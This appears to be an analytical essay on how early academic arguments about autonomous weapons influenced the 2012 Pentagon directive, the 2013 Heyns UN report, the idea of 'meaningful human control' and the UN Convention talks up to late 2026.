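No country had a public policy on autonomous weapons until 21 November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. *Losing Humanity*, the report calling for a ban, had come out two days earlier, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Both documents deal with questions that the early texts had raised, but that alone doesn't show that those texts influenced them. A footnote citing an early text, or an early author named as a drafter or meeting speaker, is good evidence of influence. Similar wording is weak evidence, because almost anyone who thinks about armed robots will ask who is to blame when one kills the wrong person.

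### Losing Humanity

*Losing Humanity*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, cites many of the early authors in its footnotes. It quotes Sharkey on the subtle cues by which people understand one another to support its claim that robots could not read intentions. It cites Krishnan for the point that people's reluctance to kill restrains cruelty in war, although he doubted that anyone could outlaw the weapons the report wanted banned. It describes Arkin's ethical governor before rejecting it, and cites Sparrow on accountability.

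Sparrow had considered the programmer, the commander and the machine as candidates for blame. Human Rights Watch added the manufacturer and rejected all four. Sparrow asked whether it would be fair to blame anyone, while Human Rights Watch was more concerned with whether a court could convict someone or a victim could sue. The legal question is easier to check but also easier to answer, because a parliament can change liability law, though doing so would not make an unfair punishment fair.

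### Directive 3000.09

In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Gubrud (2012), a physicist who had signed the Berlin statement, called the Directive "at first glance a stony rejection" of calls for a ban. The 15-page Directive was signed two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, too soon to have been a reply to it. It could have been a reply to the Berlin statement of 2010, but nothing in it shows this. The reference list in the Directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012), has eight entries, all of them the department's own documents on matters such as training and information security. The list records which other orders apply, so it does not show what the drafters had read. The most useful source on that would be Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the Directive.

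The department sorted weapons by what they may do without special permission:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, may use lethal force. If one is on an uncrewed vehicle and loses its radio link, it must not pick new targets.
- Autonomous weapons under human supervision may defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but may not select people as targets.
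- Other autonomous weapons may use only non-lethal means such as jamming, and only against equipment.

Any other system needs the approval of three senior officials before development and again before deployment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the requirements when there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

These rules resemble earlier proposals by Canning, who wanted machines to attack machines, and the Berlin majority, which allowed exceptions for protecting people from immediate threats. But the Navy was already using the Phalanx in this way, so the drafters could have started from existing practice without reading either proposal.

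The Directive deals most fully with the engineers' worries. The department defined failures to include coding errors, jamming, decoys and enemy infiltration of suppliers. It required testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and to test again after any software change. These requirements partly address the first-generation problem that Lin and colleagues described, although the department set no acceptable error rate.

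On responsibility, the 2012 US Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons required only that people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons do so "with appropriate care" and within the law. This requirement presupposes that people can answer for what the weapons do, which Sparrow had denied for machines that make their own decisions. The directive did not address whether robots might outperform soldiers or make wars easier to start.

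The Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further help from an operator. This definition is close to Krishnan's phrase about weapons that "select and attack targets by themselves", and much broader than Sparrow's idea of a machine with reasons of its own. It covers the Phalanx, because a weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A British doctrine note of 2011 reserved the word for systems that can understand a commander's higher-level intent. A military that uses the British definition can truthfully deny having any autonomous weapons, even if its ships carry the Phalanx.

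Under the American definition, software that identifies possible targets, ranks them and shows them to an operator is semi-autonomous as long as a person makes the decision. A program that shows an officer a suspect's name therefore needs no special approval from the three officials. The early authors had mostly neglected such software, and the first policy treated it as the less worrying case.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new version did not radically change the policy.

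### The UN report of 2013

The fullest documented link between the early authors and governments is Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Heyns, a South African law professor, called on states to adopt national moratoria and repeated Alston's request for a panel of experts. His footnotes show whose arguments he used:

| Subject | Early authors he cites | What he takes from them |
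|---|---|---|
| Starting wars | Asaro, Singer, Krishnan | The public may lose interest in wars that cost it no lives |
| Recognising civilians | Sharkey, Asaro | Sensors are inadequate, and the legal definition is hard to program |
| Outperforming soldiers | Arkin, Singer, Lin and colleagues | A robot can hold its fire, and soldiers do not set a very high standard |
| Responsibility | Sparrow, Arkin, Krishnan | A weapon for which nobody can answer is unacceptable, but there may be ways to assign responsibility |
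| The decision to kill | Asaro, Sparrow | The law implies that a human must decide |

Heyns cites these texts but changes at least one of their arguments. He cites *Killer Robots* for the view that a weapon is unethical if its nature makes it impossible to assign responsibility for its effects, and adds that such a weapon should also be unlawful. But he applies this to any weapon that selects and engages targets, and says that autonomy in this sense is nothing like free will. Sparrow had excluded such machines from his argument in that paper.

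Heyns therefore uses the law on commanders to give another reason for a gap. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he failed to prevent it when he knew or should have known it was planned, or if he did not punish it afterwards. Heyns doubts that commanders would understand a robot's programming well enough for this rule to apply. He also doubts that victims could sue the manufacturer, since they would have to do so from another country and would often lack the money. Because these obstacles are practical, he can suggest practical remedies, including Arkin's idea of assigning responsibility in advance, recorders with compulsory review of every lethal attack, and Krishnan's division of blame. Sparrow's objection would still apply if the officer who accepted the blame had no control over the killing.

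He is more cautious than Sharkey about whether machines can discriminate. He writes that a robot that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, while one that has to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. This is a better answer than a general yes or no because it considers where the robot is used and what it has to do.

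Heyns grants Arkin's point that robots, unlike soldiers, would not act out of revenge or panic. He also reports an argument that armies might even have a duty to use robots if they followed the law better than soldiers do. But he asks whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, and calls this "an overriding consideration". If it is wrong, robots would be unacceptable even if they saved lives overall.

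Heyns's legal support for that view is uneven. He cites a Hague Convention rule that combatants must "be commanded by a person", but the rule is a condition that militias must meet to count as lawful fighters, and it concerns who is in charge of them. A robot sent out by an officer would arguably satisfy it. His moral argument is stronger. Soldiers sometimes behave better than the law requires, and a machine built only to meet the legal minimum would not. But the civilians whom more accurate robots would save might prefer them, and he does not weigh that preference against his principle.

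Heyns also mentions, without citing anyone, that the software of opposing robots might interact badly. This was one of Altmann's main concerns, but we cannot tell from that sentence alone where Heyns got the idea.

He describes Directive 3000.09 as "a form of moratorium". This is too generous, since the three officials could approve a weapon whenever they chose.

States discussed fully autonomous weapons for the first time in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. He warned the Council of "mechanical slaughter". Two days earlier, campaigners had held an event at the UN in Geneva, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (2013). Human Rights Watch coordinated the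 campaign, and its members included the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey chaired. Some of the early authors lobbied for their own arguments through the campaign.

### From the machine's abilities to human control

In 2013, Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, began pressing for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, a phrase that campaigners and many governments adopted. Arkin and Sharkey had argued about what a robot could do, and settling that argument required better evidence about robots. Advocates of meaningful human control ask what the operator understood and could change, which can already be asked about existing weapons.

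In an invented example, a weapon that attacks military trucks mistakes one civilian truck in 100 for a military one. One operator switches it on for five minutes over a stretch of road, and another for 12 hours over a district. If 20 civilian trucks an hour enter each area, the first weapon encounters fewer than two and has about a 1 in 60 chance of making a mistake. The second encounters 240 and makes 2.4 mistakes on average. A limit on time therefore matters even if the software is the same. In 2023 the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation.

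The phrase "meaningful human control" also connects the early arguments about responsibility. Matthias had said that people can fairly answer only for what they control, so a rule that guarantees control would remove the responsibility gap he described. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, an early critic of Sparrow's conclusion, tried to make the idea precise. They proposed that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons and its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Their work is a documented link between the early debate and the theory of human control, though not between that debate and any treaty.

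Nobody has agreed how much control counts as "meaningful human control", so governments that want very different rules can all support the phrase. This is a serious weakness. Critics can use the phrase to ask whether a hurried approval is enough, but they cannot settle the question without an agreed standard.

American officials have preferred the Directive's wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", while campaigners had asked for human control. The expert group's chair combined the two terms in a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The new phrase reads like a compromise. Reaching Critical Will reports that at an informal meeting on the draft text in early 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit weapons that did not allow for human judgement or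 control.

### The talks in Geneva

In November 2013, 117 parties to the Convention agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. Arkin and Sharkey debated each other at that meeting, and Lin spoke at the one in 2015, so diplomats heard the early arguments from the people who had made them. It is harder to establish whether this testimony changed any government's position, because governments also had military and commercial reasons for what they said.

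After three such meetings, the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The phrase "without prejudging its nature" let states that opposed a treaty take part without conceding that there should be one. In 2024 the group began to produce a draft, which the chair revised after each session.

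Support for negotiations on that draft grew during 2026. The women's peace organisation WILPF counted over 40 supporting states at the start of the March session and over 70 at the end. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the Convention among the supporters. The UN General Assembly had already called for the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" in resolution 80/57.

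The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, although the text was not yet public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a new resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Red Cross said 163 states supported the resolution, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December.

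The Convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ended early the next morning without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, says that more than 100 states wanted a treaty, that Russia obstructed tougher limits, and that the United States did not support binding rules. The Convention's members decide by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block a mandate.

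The experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, though the Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both assessments are fair, because the experts have a mandate for the first time to write an instrument rather than a list of elements, but a state that does not want a treaty can use the consensus rule to block one in 2028.

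### The founding questions in the current texts

Of the early questions, responsibility has survived best. In 2019 the experts agreed on a set of guiding principles, one of which holds that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This is consistent with Sparrow's view that a robot cannot take the blame, but it does not resolve his claim that blaming a commander may be unfair. Governments can order commanders to accept responsibility, but the order will be fair only if the commanders also have enough control, so the rules on responsibility and human control depend on each other. Traceability also matters for responsibility, and in early 2026 some participants complained that the draft no longer included agreed language on it.

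The early question of whether robots could tell civilians from combatants is now debated as a question about whether their effects can be predicted. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the Red Cross warned that weapons whose effects are hard to predict and limit make it difficult to obey the rules protecting civilians. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people directly. The second ban would apply however well a robot recognised civilians. It resembles Canning's earlier rule, though he would have allowed attacks on people if a person approved them, and there is no sign that the Red Cross took it from him. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) adds algorithmic bias to the older worries about unlawful killing and accountability.

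Arkin's claim that robots could outperform soldiers has become an argument against strict rules. In 2018 the United States gave the experts at the UN talks a working paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons technologies, such as more precise attacks that spare civilians. The United States had invested heavily in precise weapons and could have made this argument without Arkin. The comparison with soldiers matters less under a rule on human control, because a weapon could outperform the average soldier and still give its operator too little control to be lawful.

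Asaro's worry that robots would make it easier to go to war appears mainly outside the Convention. In a 2023 resolution the General Assembly expressed concern that autonomous weapons could lower "the threshold for conflict", a phrase close to the wording in the robot arms control committee's mission statement. Campaigners from the committee were lobbying governments by then, so influence is plausible, but the resolution cites no one. The Convention covers weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. A robot that spared every civilian but made governments more willing to go to war would fall outside its purpose.
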